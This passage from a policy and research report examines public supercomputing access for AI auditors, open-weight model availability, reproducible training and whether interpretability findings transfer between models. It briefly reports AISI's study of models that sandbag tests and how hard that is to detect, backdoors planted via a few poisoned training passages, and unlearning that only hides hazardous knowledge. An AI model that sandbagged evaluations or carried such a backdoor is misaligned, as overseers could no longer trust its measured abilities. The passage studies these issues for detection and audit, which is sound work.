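A nonprofit evaluator's position is less clear. The science route accepts research institutes and scientific users even if they have no public funding, so an evaluator that publishes its research has a good case. However, LUMI describes its free access as mainly for publicly funded work. The evaluator might also qualify as a small company, because EU law defines an enterprise by its economic activity rather than its legal form, and some nonprofits charge for evaluations.

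As a result, an auditing firm could be running Llama 3.1 405B next week, while a professor planning the same experiment waits for a cut-off date. They could avoid the wait by working together, if the firm applied and the project served the firm's own product development.

Applicants must also be in an eligible country. For the older supercomputers, EuroHPC's list extends beyond the EU to Britain, Switzerland, Israel and Türkiye, among others. It doesn't include the United States, so an American evaluator would need a European branch or partner.

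EuroHPC's general conditions are less demanding for auditors than NAIRR's. Users have to acknowledge EuroHPC in related publications, contribute to its events and submit a final report. The conditions don't require auditors to publish their findings, though individual calls can add requirements.

### What the grant leaves to the user

The OECD's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU)* (2026) describes the program as an in-kind subsidy. Successful applicants get machine time and technical help instead of having to pay a cloud company. Through the EPICURE project, for example, experts give users free help running their code efficiently across many chips.

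The applicant still has to copy the weights to the supercomputer, split the model across chips, install a library such as NNsight and write the experiment. She also has to work around time limits on jobs, which caused eDIF serious trouble in Erlangen. The team in the example would have to reload the model every morning, which would take about four minutes at the loading speed in NDIF's tests if 16 chips were free.

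A shared copy of the model would remove most of this work, but EuroHPC's list of what a factory contains includes nothing like NDIF. The closest item is "AI artifacts", which may include trained models, but users who downloaded a model would each still have to set up their own copy. LUMI AI Factory's *FAQ* describes packages of computing time and data for organizations that want to develop and deploy AI. An individual factory could decide to host a model for inspection, and the eDIF group has already adapted NDIF's software to a European supercomputer.

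EuroHPC also doesn't reserve machine time for safety or interpretability. The science call has a focus on "ethical" AI, which a safety researcher could cite in her application, but she would compete with applicants for every other scientific use of AI.

### The planned gigafactories

The EU also wants up to seven much larger centers, called gigafactories. Four would have at least 75,000 AI chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). EuroHPC expects the largest AI Factories to have about 25,000 chips. Companies would lead the gigafactory projects, and EuroHPC and national governments would buy computing time from them. The headline investment is €30 billion, but the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion of it.

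Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the European Commission had moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December 2026 after receiving none. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because few companies would submit a bid of this size three weeks early. An earlier, nonbinding call drew 76 responses, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*.

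Government budgets seem to be a more serious obstacle. In November, EuroHPC again extended the deadline for one of the tender's two parts, to 4 February 2027, so that countries could finish approving their contributions (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) covers both parts). The winners have 18 months from selection to begin operating (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026), so their deadline would fall in about the second half of 2028.

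Researchers are among the intended users, but interpretability work doesn't need machines this large. Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16 bits would fit on less than a thousandth of the chips in the smallest gigafactory.

### Isambard-AI and the British routes

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is meant to support economic growth and to relieve what the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* calls an "acute under-provision" of public computing for AI research. The government expects to have invested over £350 million in AIRR's first two supercomputers by 2030. It has promised another £1 billion to increase AIRR's capacity twentyfold by then.

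Most of the present capacity is in Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. That is four times as many chips of this generation as all the machines on NAIRR's January 2026 list combined. Each chip has 96 gigabytes of GPU memory, and each node has four chips. Fifteen nodes could therefore hold Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16 bits, and the whole machine could hold ninety copies. The other site is Cambridge, where the UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists a machine called Zenith in place of the older Dawn.

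| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | First-time users and teams testing their methods, from any UK organization | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organizations developing a product | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator (closed in January 2026) | Larger research projects | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months |
| AI for Science call (closed in July 2026) | UK-based researchers and AI developers | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

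The Gateway limit is enough for a group to experiment on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top open-weight model, for three months if the group runs it at 4 bits and releases the chips at the end of each working day. At 4 bits, the model fits on four nodes, or 16 chips, and using those for eight hours on each of 65 working days takes 8,320 GPU-hours. At 16 bits, the model needs 60 chips, and the grant would run out after about four working weeks.

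Larger grants come through calls on particular subjects. The summer 2026 call offered up to 1.4 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 160 chips for a year, or 3% of Isambard-AI. Keeping Kimi K3.1 Pro loaded at 16 bits for a year would take only 526,000 GPU-hours. But the call was for work in fields such as materials, nuclear fusion, medicine and quantum technology, according to ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research*. A project on model internals could at best have applied under AI-driven research and discovery, which is mainly about using AI to do science. The call also provided no money for salaries.

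An earlier call, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), suited interpretability better because the first of its four priorities was fundamental AI research, with a preference for "embodied" AI such as robots. Only universities and public research organizations could apply, and they had a week to do so.

Only research organizations can use Britain's AIRR for fundamental research. Other applicants can use it for feasibility studies, industrial research and experimental development. An auditing firm could therefore use a Gateway grant to turn a known probing method into a working test, but not to study how models represent truth in general. Rapid Access covers development before a product goes on sale, which probably excludes commercial audits that use the finished product. All projects must take place in Britain and aim to benefit the country.

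| Applicant | Best European route | Best British route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University group | AI for Science, or a Benchmark or Development grant for a first test | Gateway |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Probably AI for Science | Gateway, with fundamental research only if it counts as a research organization |
| Small auditing firm | Playground or Fast Lane | Rapid Access to develop a product, Gateway to test a method |

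British groups may be able to use EuroHPC's computing as well as Britain's, at least on EuroHPC's older machines. Britain also has an antenna of the German AI factory HammerHAI. The UK government (2025) planned to fund the antenna jointly with EuroHPC.

### What the AI Security Institute runs on Isambard-AI

AISI has used Isambard-AI since the machine's earliest pilots and considers it a critical part of its safety research, according to its own summary of a talk in the draft program for *Isambard Summit 2026*. The conference is held by the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which operates the machine. AISI's work on the machine ranges from daily interactive coding to large-scale training and fine-tuning.

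Training and fine-tuning change a model's weights, so AISI must have the weights of the models it uses for these jobs. The models are presumably open-weight ones or ones AISI trained itself, but the summary doesn't name them or give the number of GPU-hours.

A second AISI talk on the program is about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A model that did this on a test of dangerous abilities would seem safer than it was. In AISI's game, a red team prepared models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team tried to detect those with ten methods. AISI concluded that current methods may not be reliable enough. The more effective ones also required deep access to the model, which outside evaluators often lack. AISI presents its first talk as an introduction to its others, so at least some of this work probably ran on Isambard-AI.

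This is the clearest case in either program of public computing supporting the study of unsafe behavior in AI models. However, an independent auditor can't infer much from it about her own chances of getting access, because AISI is part of the government and its daily use since the pilot stage goes well beyond what a three-month Gateway grant allows.

Isambard-AI may also be more practical for hosting a shared model than the supercomputer in Erlangen, where eDIF had to rewrite its containers. At the same conference, engineers from HPE, which supplied Isambard-AI, planned to describe how they keep network traffic from different users' containers separate on that system. Another HPE talk covers software for serving models on this type of system.

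### Innovation, science and the needs of auditors

The European program is meant to produce companies, and the British one to produce growth and scientific discoveries. There is a good case for both aims. Computing is a large cost for a young company. At the Amazon price from the 2024 Brown survey, about $1.86 per A100-hour, a full Fast Lane grant is worth roughly $93,000. A government that wants AI companies at home can use such grants to support many of them without predicting which will succeed. The machines also lose value as newer chips appear, so it makes sense to give time on them to people who will keep them in use.

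A defender of this approach could add that auditors don't need priority. The project on Llama 3.1 405B takes 11,600 GPU-hours. A small firm can get that much from EuroHPC within days, and a university can get most of it from Gateway. The EU can also use its legal powers over model developers, and computing grants don't affect those powers.

An auditor needs repeated access as well as enough hours. A start-up can train its model in three months and then sell it, but an auditor has to compare each new model a developer releases with the old ones, often at short notice. She would have to apply again each time and set everything up from the beginning. A promising start-up can also raise money from investors to buy computing, whereas an auditor who publishes her findings gives away most of their value. Economists usually consider that a reason for public funding.

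As with NAIRR, a permanently loaded shared model would meet this need better than more grants, and it would take little computing time from companies or scientists. Sixteen of Isambard-AI's chips, 0.3% of the total, would keep Kimi K3.1 Pro loaded at 4-bit precision all year for every auditor and university group in the country.

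## Where the models come from and how open they are

NDIF and Isambard-AI can host a shared copy of a model only if its developer has published the weights. In late 2026, nearly all the developers of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese companies, and they could stop publishing weights.

### Who releases the strongest open-weight models

Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. The table shows the top seven in November 2026. Active parameters are those used to process each token, and the score measures general capability.

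| Model | Developer | Parameters | Active parameters | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 341 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 774 billion | 50 billion | 327 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 16 billion | 324 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753 billion | 40 billion | 323 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI | 560 billion | 25 billion | 322 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 321 |
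| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | 180 billion | 6 billion | 320 |

All seven come from China, and so do the next four models on the list. In Raschka's December comparison, the strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 14 points behind Kimi.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next may be the most useful of these for a university group. It scores 21 points lower than Kimi but has only about a fifteenth of the parameters. Its weights take 90 gigabytes at 4 bits, so they fit on two A100s.

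### What the terms allow

Moonshot put Kimi's weights on Hugging Face in early November for others to run themselves, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a license specific to this model instead of a standard open-source one. Such a license could set different terms for a professor running the model for her own group and a public service hosting it for hundreds of people, so NDIF would have to check the terms of each model it wanted to offer.

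The page's loading instructions also turn on `trust_remote_code`, an option that lets Python code from Moonshot run on the user's machine. The operator of a shared server would need to inspect that code first, because it would run alongside every user's experiments.

Developers also decide what a published model can do. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and said that this reduced the model's hacking skills (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This precaution is sensible because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, but it makes Kimi less useful for studying how an AI system plans a cyberattack than its general score suggests.

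### What would happen if the releases stopped

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology. It exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, and anything already public. Open-source exports would need only a simplified license.

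The API exemption would protect most foreign customers, who only want a model's answers, but not people who study internals. Moonshot published Kimi's weights before the consultation closed on November 15, so the proposal did not deter that release.

The Chinese government has reasons both to support and to restrict open-weight models. In July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported that month that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. But the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* describes support for open weights as a hedge against American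 bans on computing exports.

Moonshot has its own commercial reason to publish model weights. It stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights allowed companies with spare chips to host the model. This reason would matter less if Moonshot had enough chips.

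A US ban looks less likely for now. The US government debated one in the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The White House's voluntary framework for AI developers states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), which reported on the unpublished text.

The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, warns that a cut-off of Chinese open models could be devastating for research institutions abroad. For research on internals, the damage would probably be gradual, because laboratories would keep the weights they had already downloaded. If Chinese releases stopped and American developers maintained their pace, open models' lag behind closed ones would settle at around Amazon Ergo's 177 days, up from Kimi's 93. If everyone stopped releasing open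 models, Kimi would be 458 days behind after a year.

NDIF's users might not notice for some time, since the models it featured in June were all more than a year old.

### Which questions need weights, and which need training data

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines what researchers can validly conclude from each kind of model.

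A closed model is enough to show that something is possible. If a chatbot produces a mathematical proof, a mathematician can check it line by line, and its validity doesn't depend on how the system found it. Similarly, a single recorded conversation can show that a product can give dangerous advice.

Michaelov and colleagues see three obstacles to more general conclusions:

- **The model may change.** Between March and June 2023, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognizing prime numbers shifted by up to 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the comparison.
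- **The model is only part of the product.** A company may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator. A user who sees a correct sum can't tell whether the model or the calculator produced it.
- **The product returns too little information.** Most closed systems provide text but not the probabilities behind it, and none that the group knows of provides activations.

Open weights solve the first two problems, because the researcher can keep a fixed copy and run it without the rest of the product. They also solve much of the third. In one of the group's examples, a camper who has forgotten her pillow stuffs an old sweater with something else. A model with some grasp of the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its first choice is another word. To test this, a researcher needs the model's probabilities for two words she has chosen. Asking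 a chatbot which word is better would also measure how well the system answers questions.

Some questions require the training data as well. If an open-weight model does very well on a medical exam, it may have learned medicine, or the exam may have been in its training data. A researcher can't settle this by inspecting the weights. She needs to search the data, and she also needs checkpoints to find out when the ability appeared during training. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, similarly notes that researchers can investigate where a model stores knowledge from a particular source only if the developer discloses both the parameters and the sources.

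Michaelov and colleagues advise scientists to use an open-weight model whenever they can, and say that reviewers may reject papers that fail to justify conclusions drawn from closed ones. This is good advice for anyone making claims about language models in general, but it doesn't help an auditor studying Claude Fable 5.2, because switching to Kimi would change the subject of her study. The group makes an exception for research on the social effects and harms of products that people use.

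### Fully open models built with public money

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, develops the Olmo family of fully open models. In August 2025, the NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build open models for science. The NSF's share is $75 million, more than eight times NDIF's grant. The largest version of Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters.

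Switzerland's Apertus is larger, with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained it on about 15 trillion tokens using Alps, a public supercomputer, and released it in September 2025. The research program behind it started with 20 million Swiss francs and more than 10 million GPU-hours, seven times as many as the largest grant in Britain's summer 2026 call.

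Olmo 3 and Apertus were both well behind the frontier when they came out. Ai2 presented its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model as close to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which was then about seven months old and had never been one of the most capable models. The Swiss developers compared Apertus with Llama 3, which Meta had released in the spring of 2024. These comparisons imply that Olmo 3 lagged the frontier by more than seven months and Apertus by more than sixteen. The best open-weight models today lag by three to seven months.

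Many university groups have the hardware to run either model without a national facility. At 16 bits, Olmo 3 fits on one A100 and Apertus on two. Shared computing matters more for comparing dozens of checkpoints, or for retraining a model on altered data to see what changes.

### How OPEN-1B makes a training run auditable

Even when a developer publishes all its data and code, an outsider can't confirm that they produced the published weights. Repeating the training gives slightly different weights because rounding errors vary between runs.

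An outsider who retrains a model on the data its developer disclosed can get different weights even if the disclosure was complete, because computers round as they add, and the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the discrepancies build up over a training run. When the weights don't match, the outsider can't tell whether the cause is rounding or undisclosed data, which could have planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers.

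*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model so that anyone can reproduce each step exactly. The training software adds numbers in the same order and applies the same rounding rules on every type of chip. It also keeps the training data in the same order, however many chips are used.

Training took 80,957 steps, each of which processed a batch of text and then adjusted the weights. Gensyn published a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each step. A hash is a short code computed from the model's full state, and changing even one digit of that state would almost certainly change the code. To audit a step, a volunteer loads the preceding state and replays the work of Gensyn's 48 GPUs, one after another, on her own machine. She then compares her hash with the published one.

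A typical step took 28 seconds on the 48 H100s, or about 22 GPU-minutes, and the whole run used about 32,000 GPU-hours. Gensyn wants many volunteers to share the work, but one NAIRR or Fast Lane grant of 50,000 GPU-hours could cover the whole run.

Complete coverage matters because Donaghy and colleagues note that a few pieces of data can be enough for a backdoor. A main-phase step processes 1,152 passages of about 4,000 tokens each, so a developer might need to tamper with only one. If auditors checked a random fraction *f* of the steps and *k* steps were false, their chance of finding at least one would be about

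1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If they checked 1% of the steps, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one false step if there were a hundred, but only a 1% chance if there were just one.

A successful audit proves that the declared data and procedure produced the weights, but not that the data is harmless. Someone would still have to search 400 billion tokens for anything suspicious. The library that performs the exact arithmetic is also proprietary, which conflicts with the project's aim of replacing trust with verification.

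The guarantee made training about five times slower than with ordinary optimized software. Partly for that reason, Gensyn used a tenth as much text as Ai2 had for OLMo 2 1B, a model in the same size class. OPEN-1B scores lower than OLMo 2 1B on eight of ten tests. It gets 25.9% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve, and 1.5% on grade-school math problems. Csordás and colleagues' experiments on how models use their layers for such problems would make little sense on OPEN-1B, because it can hardly solve any. It is also a base model, without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so researchers can't use it to study how that training changes a model's behavior.

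### Whether a fully open model could be larger

The models that outsiders can examine most completely are the least like frontier systems. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the closest to the frontier, but outsiders can't trace its abilities back to specific training data. They can do this with Apertus, whose abilities resemble those of models from 2024. With OPEN-1B, they can also verify the arithmetic of training, but the model can do very little.

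Exact audits are difficult mainly because they require so much computation. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and by that measure Apertus took about 1,600 times as much as OPEN-1B. At Gensyn's efficiency, replaying a run the size of Apertus's would take some 52 million GPU-hours, more than Isambard-AI could supply in a year. Partial audits would be feasible, but they would probably miss tampering limited to a few steps.

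Publishing the data, code and checkpoints adds little to the cost of training, so a fully open model could be much larger than Apertus. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. A model with Kimi's 104 billion active parameters, trained on as much text as Apertus, would need

6 × 104 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

If each of Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips managed 300 trillion operations per second, the machine could do this in about 66 days. That is 8.7 million GPU-hours, or about six of the largest grants in Britain's summer call. The estimate is a lower bound because it leaves out failed attempts, data preparation and the later training that gives leading models much of their skill. The resulting model would probably be weaker than Kimi, and publishing everything might weaken it further, because a developer can only release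 data it has the right to share.

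## Why findings about one model's internals might hold for another

Suppose a university group finds that Llama 3.1 405B internally tracks whether a statement it is making is false. An auditor studying Claude Fable 5.2 wants to know whether Claude does the same. She can't repeat the experiment without Claude's weights, so she has to judge how likely a finding about one model is to hold for another.

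### What "transfer" can mean

Researchers use "transfer" for three different claims. The table shows what each would mean for a probe that detects false statements in Llama.

| Claim | What it would mean for the probe | Access needed to the other model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The method works there too | A new probe, fitted to the other model's activations, also separates true statements from false ones | Reading activations |
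| The finding is true there too | The other model also tracks falsehood and uses that information | None to predict this, but reading and changing activations to confirm it |
| The product works there too | Llama's own probe works on the other model after a conversion | Reading activations (and changing them, if the product is a steering direction) |

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A new probe trained on Claude might work even if Claude never uses the information it detects. Claude might also encode falsehood, but so differently from Llama that a probe trained on Llama would not work on Claude.

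An auditor with black-box access can use only the claim about the finding. She can predict from it how Claude will behave and test that prediction, but the test is weak evidence because a different mechanism could produce the same behavior.

### Whether capable models become more alike

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. Their main reason is that all training data comes from the same world. A model that has to predict many different things about that world has fewer workable ways to represent it than a model with one narrow task.

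It is hard to test this directly, because activation number 17 in one model has nothing to do with number 17 in another, and the lists may differ in length. The group therefore compared which inputs each model treats as similar. They gave two models the same *n* inputs and found, for each input *i*, the *k* other inputs with the closest activations. If *N*_A(*i*) and *N*_B(*i*) are the two models' sets of neighbors, the similarity score is

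(1/*n*) × the sum over all *i* of |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*.

With *k* = 3, one model might place a sentence about the Louvre closest to sentences about the Prado, the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. If another model's three nearest sentences were about the Prado, the Eiffel Tower and the Seine, the models would share two of their three neighbors, and the Louvre sentence would contribute 0.67 to the average.

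The group also compared language models with vision models, giving the language models captions and the vision models the matching pictures. Language models that predicted text better were more similar to the vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16. Random neighbors would give about 0.01 in this test, which used 1,024 pairs and *k* = 10. The similarity was therefore above chance, but most of the models' neighbors still differed, and the group left open how much of the gap was noise.

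Individual neurons often don't match across models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights and found that 1–5% of neurons responded to the same tokens in all five. This doesn't refute the convergence hypothesis, because two models can encode the same information in different combinations of neurons. But a researcher can't expect to find a particular neuron from one model in another.

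Larger patterns seem to carry over better between models. Csordás and colleagues found that layers at the same relative depth corresponded best in two independently trained Qwen models, and Prakash and colleagues found the lookback mechanism in both Llama and Qwen. The lookback result is stronger evidence for the auditor because the two models come from different companies and the researchers tested the mechanism by changing activations.

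### Moving a direction from one model to another

A more demanding test of similarity is to take something made for one model and use it in another. Researchers have tried this with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that push a model towards some behavior when added to its activations. To make one, a researcher collects prompts that show the behavior and prompts that don't, and averages the activations *h* at one layer for each group. The steering vector is the difference:

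*v* = average *h* with the behavior − average *h* without it.

During a run, she replaces *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength.

To move *v* to a larger model, she needs a rule that converts the small model's activations into the large model's. She can run both on the same text and choose a matrix *A* and an offset *p* that make *Ah* + *p* as close as possible to the large model's activations. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), the converted steering vector is then

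*v*′ = *Av* + *p*.

As a toy example, suppose the small model has two activations, *x* and *y*, and the large model has three. Let the best conversion be (2*x* + 1, *y* + 1, *x* + *y* + 1), so the offset *p* is (1, 1, 1). The small model's activations average (3, 1) when it answers in French and (1, 2) when it answers in English, so its French steering vector is (2, −1). The conversion turns the two averages into (7, 2, 5) and (3, 3, 4), which differ by (4, −1, 1). This difference equals *Av* because the subtraction cancels the offset. Including *p* would give (5, 0, 2), which adds a push unrelated to French. For this kind of vector it seems better to leave the offset out, as *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) does where possible.

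In that study, the researchers took vectors that change the language of Gemma 2 2B's responses and converted them for use in Gemma 2 9B. They used activations from layer 20 of the small model and layer 33 of the large one, both a little over three-quarters of the way through. The results fell into two clusters, with the converted vectors working well for some languages and poorly for others. An average success rate would therefore be misleading, since a user needs to know which cluster her vector is in. The researchers also moved probes from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M and tested them on eight classification tasks.

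In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), researchers fitted the conversion without running the models on any text. They used only the unembedding vectors, the weights that turn a model's final activations into a score for each token. They steered Llama 3 8B with converted vectors from the 1B and 3B models. Changing the strength of a converted vector usually had similar effects to changing the strength of the original.

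The models in each of these pairs are closely related, so the results are weaker evidence of convergence. The two Pythia models saw the same training data in the same order. Google trained both Gemma models to imitate a larger model, and Meta made its 1B and 3B Llama models by removing parts of the 8B model and training what remained to imitate larger Llamas. Models that different companies built separately may have less in common, so a conversion between them could work much less well.

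Converting another model's steering vector for use in Claude would require access to Claude's activations, both to fit the conversion and to use the vector. Someone with that access could make a steering vector for Claude directly. Conversion can save work when a researcher has many vectors to move, but it doesn't give outsiders access to a closed model's activations.

### Differences in scale, architecture and later training

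A small model may work on the same principles as a large one without doing most of what the large one does. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to process a token. For each model, the group kept the neurons with the strongest activations, set the rest to zero and allowed the model's prediction error (its loss) to rise by 2.9%.

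The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000 per token. The largest, with 27 billion, needed only 21.5%, but that was about 286,000 per token. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models, which use the whole network for every token, though by as little as 1.4 times in IBM's Granite. An explanation that covered everything important in the small Gemma could therefore miss most of what matters in the large one, although these counts don't show that large models use different mechanisms.

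Differences in architecture can also mislead researchers. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called the router sends each token to only some parts of the network, called experts, so the neurons in an expert process only the tokens sent there. The group found that these neurons seemed unusually selective, with their strongest activations on only a few distinct tokens. In two of these models, the neurons looked almost as selective when the group sorted the same tokens with a standard grouping algorithm instead of the router, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. A researcher who generalized from these neurons to a dense model would expect its neurons to be more selective than they are.

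Findings about a base model may also hold for versions of it that have been trained further. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in several further-trained open-weight models, including some deliberately trained to misbehave, with the same neuron in the base version. They found that the new training reused what the neurons already did.

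They also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This helps researchers who want to apply a finding about a base model to its descendants, because the internals change less than the behavior. But it also means two models with similar internals can behave very differently, so researchers can't tell how a model will behave just from a finding about the knowledge it contains.

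### Probes that fail on new data

A probe can fail even on the model it was made for. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler studied why probes that detect truth in plain statements, such as "Paris is in France", often fail on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in Italy".

They found that two directions in the activations vary with truth. One, *g*, works the same way for both kinds of statement. The other, *r*, reverses when the statement contains "not". The difference between true and false statements therefore points along *g* + *r* for plain statements and *g* − *r* for negated ones. A probe fitted only to plain statements measures activations along *g* + *r*, so its ability to separate negated statements depends on

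(*g* + *r*) · (*g* − *r*) = ‖*g*‖² − ‖*r*‖².

If the two directions are equally strong, the result is zero and the probe detects no difference. If *r* is stronger, the probe labels true statements as false. Fitting the probe to both kinds of statement solves the problem.

The group found this two-part pattern in models from Meta, Google and Mistral, whereas a carelessly made probe couldn't be trusted even within a single model. An auditor should therefore be more willing to rely on a finding like this one than on a particular probe.

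Steering vectors have the same weakness. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) found that a vector worked best on text similar to its training data. Models using the vector beat Google Translate on certain tasks, but fell slightly behind it when the test text differed from the training text. Vectors also transferred less well between languages that the model represented less similarly.

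### The dead salmon problem

Before asking whether a finding transfers, a researcher should check that it reflects something the model learned. Maxime Méloux and three colleagues raise this problem in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for false positives.

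Méloux and colleagues gave BERT, an older language model, random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 movie-review sentences through it. Some of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

The correlations are easy to explain. At the usual threshold, about one in twenty tests of noise comes out positive, so 600 tests would yield about 30 "discoveries". A standard correction removes them. The probe's result is harder to dismiss because the probe may be detecting real information, though that information came from the input and the model did nothing useful with it. Random weights scramble the words of a sentence but don't erase them, so a probe can learn that whatever "awful" turns into tends to mean a bad review.

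The group cites similar results for most of the field's other methods, including sparse autoencoders, attribution, and searches for circuits (groups of components that carry out a task).

Their basic remedy is to run the same analysis on randomized versions of the model. If *B* random versions give *m* scores at least as high as the real one, the probability of such a result without any learned mechanism is estimated as

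(*m* + 1) / (*B* + 1).

Suppose a probe scores 90% on a trained model, and 20 random versions all score between 68% and 74%. The estimated p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Training added about 19 percentage points, which is a more accurate measure of its effect than the probe's 40-point lead over a coin flip.

Researchers can use fewer resources by shuffling the labels or rotating the activations at random instead of randomizing the whole model. Either method would suit NDIF's users, who can't randomize the weights of a model that other people are using. Partly trained checkpoints are also a useful comparison where developers have published them.

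A comparison with random networks doesn't solve what the group considers the deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. They treat an explanation as a simplified model that should correctly answer questions about the network, such as what it would output after a particular patch. If *q* is such a question, the error of an explanation *e* is

*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(the network's answer, *e*'s answer),

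where *D* measures how far apart the answers are. Only if one explanation has a lower error than all the others does the evidence single it out.

In the Louvre example, copying activations at one token after the sixth layer was enough to change "Paris" to "Rome". Another route through the model might also be enough, and a researcher who tested only the first would have an incomplete explanation. She could run more tests to tell the routes apart, such as patching one while blocking the other. If she still couldn't, Méloux and colleagues would have her report all the remaining explanations and her uncertainty.

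The group doesn't expect this of exploratory work, which is meant to produce ideas rather than test them. It says that many of the improvements to methods so far have been statistical, such as random baselines, and were introduced one method at a time. This is its reply to the objection that better methods will fix the problem without new statistics.

Claims that findings transfer between models need controls. If a method would find a pattern even in untrained networks, finding it in both Llama and Qwen is no evidence of what the two models learned. A steering vector converted from one model for use in another should likewise be compared with a random vector of the same length, since adding any large enough vector will change a model's output.

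### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

A method that worked on every model would be valuable even if findings had to be checked again for each model. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that we already have such a method in reading individual neurons. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped develop the study of neurons at OpenAI.

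Most researchers had given up on studying individual neurons because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that when a network has more concepts than neurons, unrelated concepts share neurons. If that is right, researchers have to separate these concepts in each model before they can study it, usually by training a sparse autoencoder on its activations.

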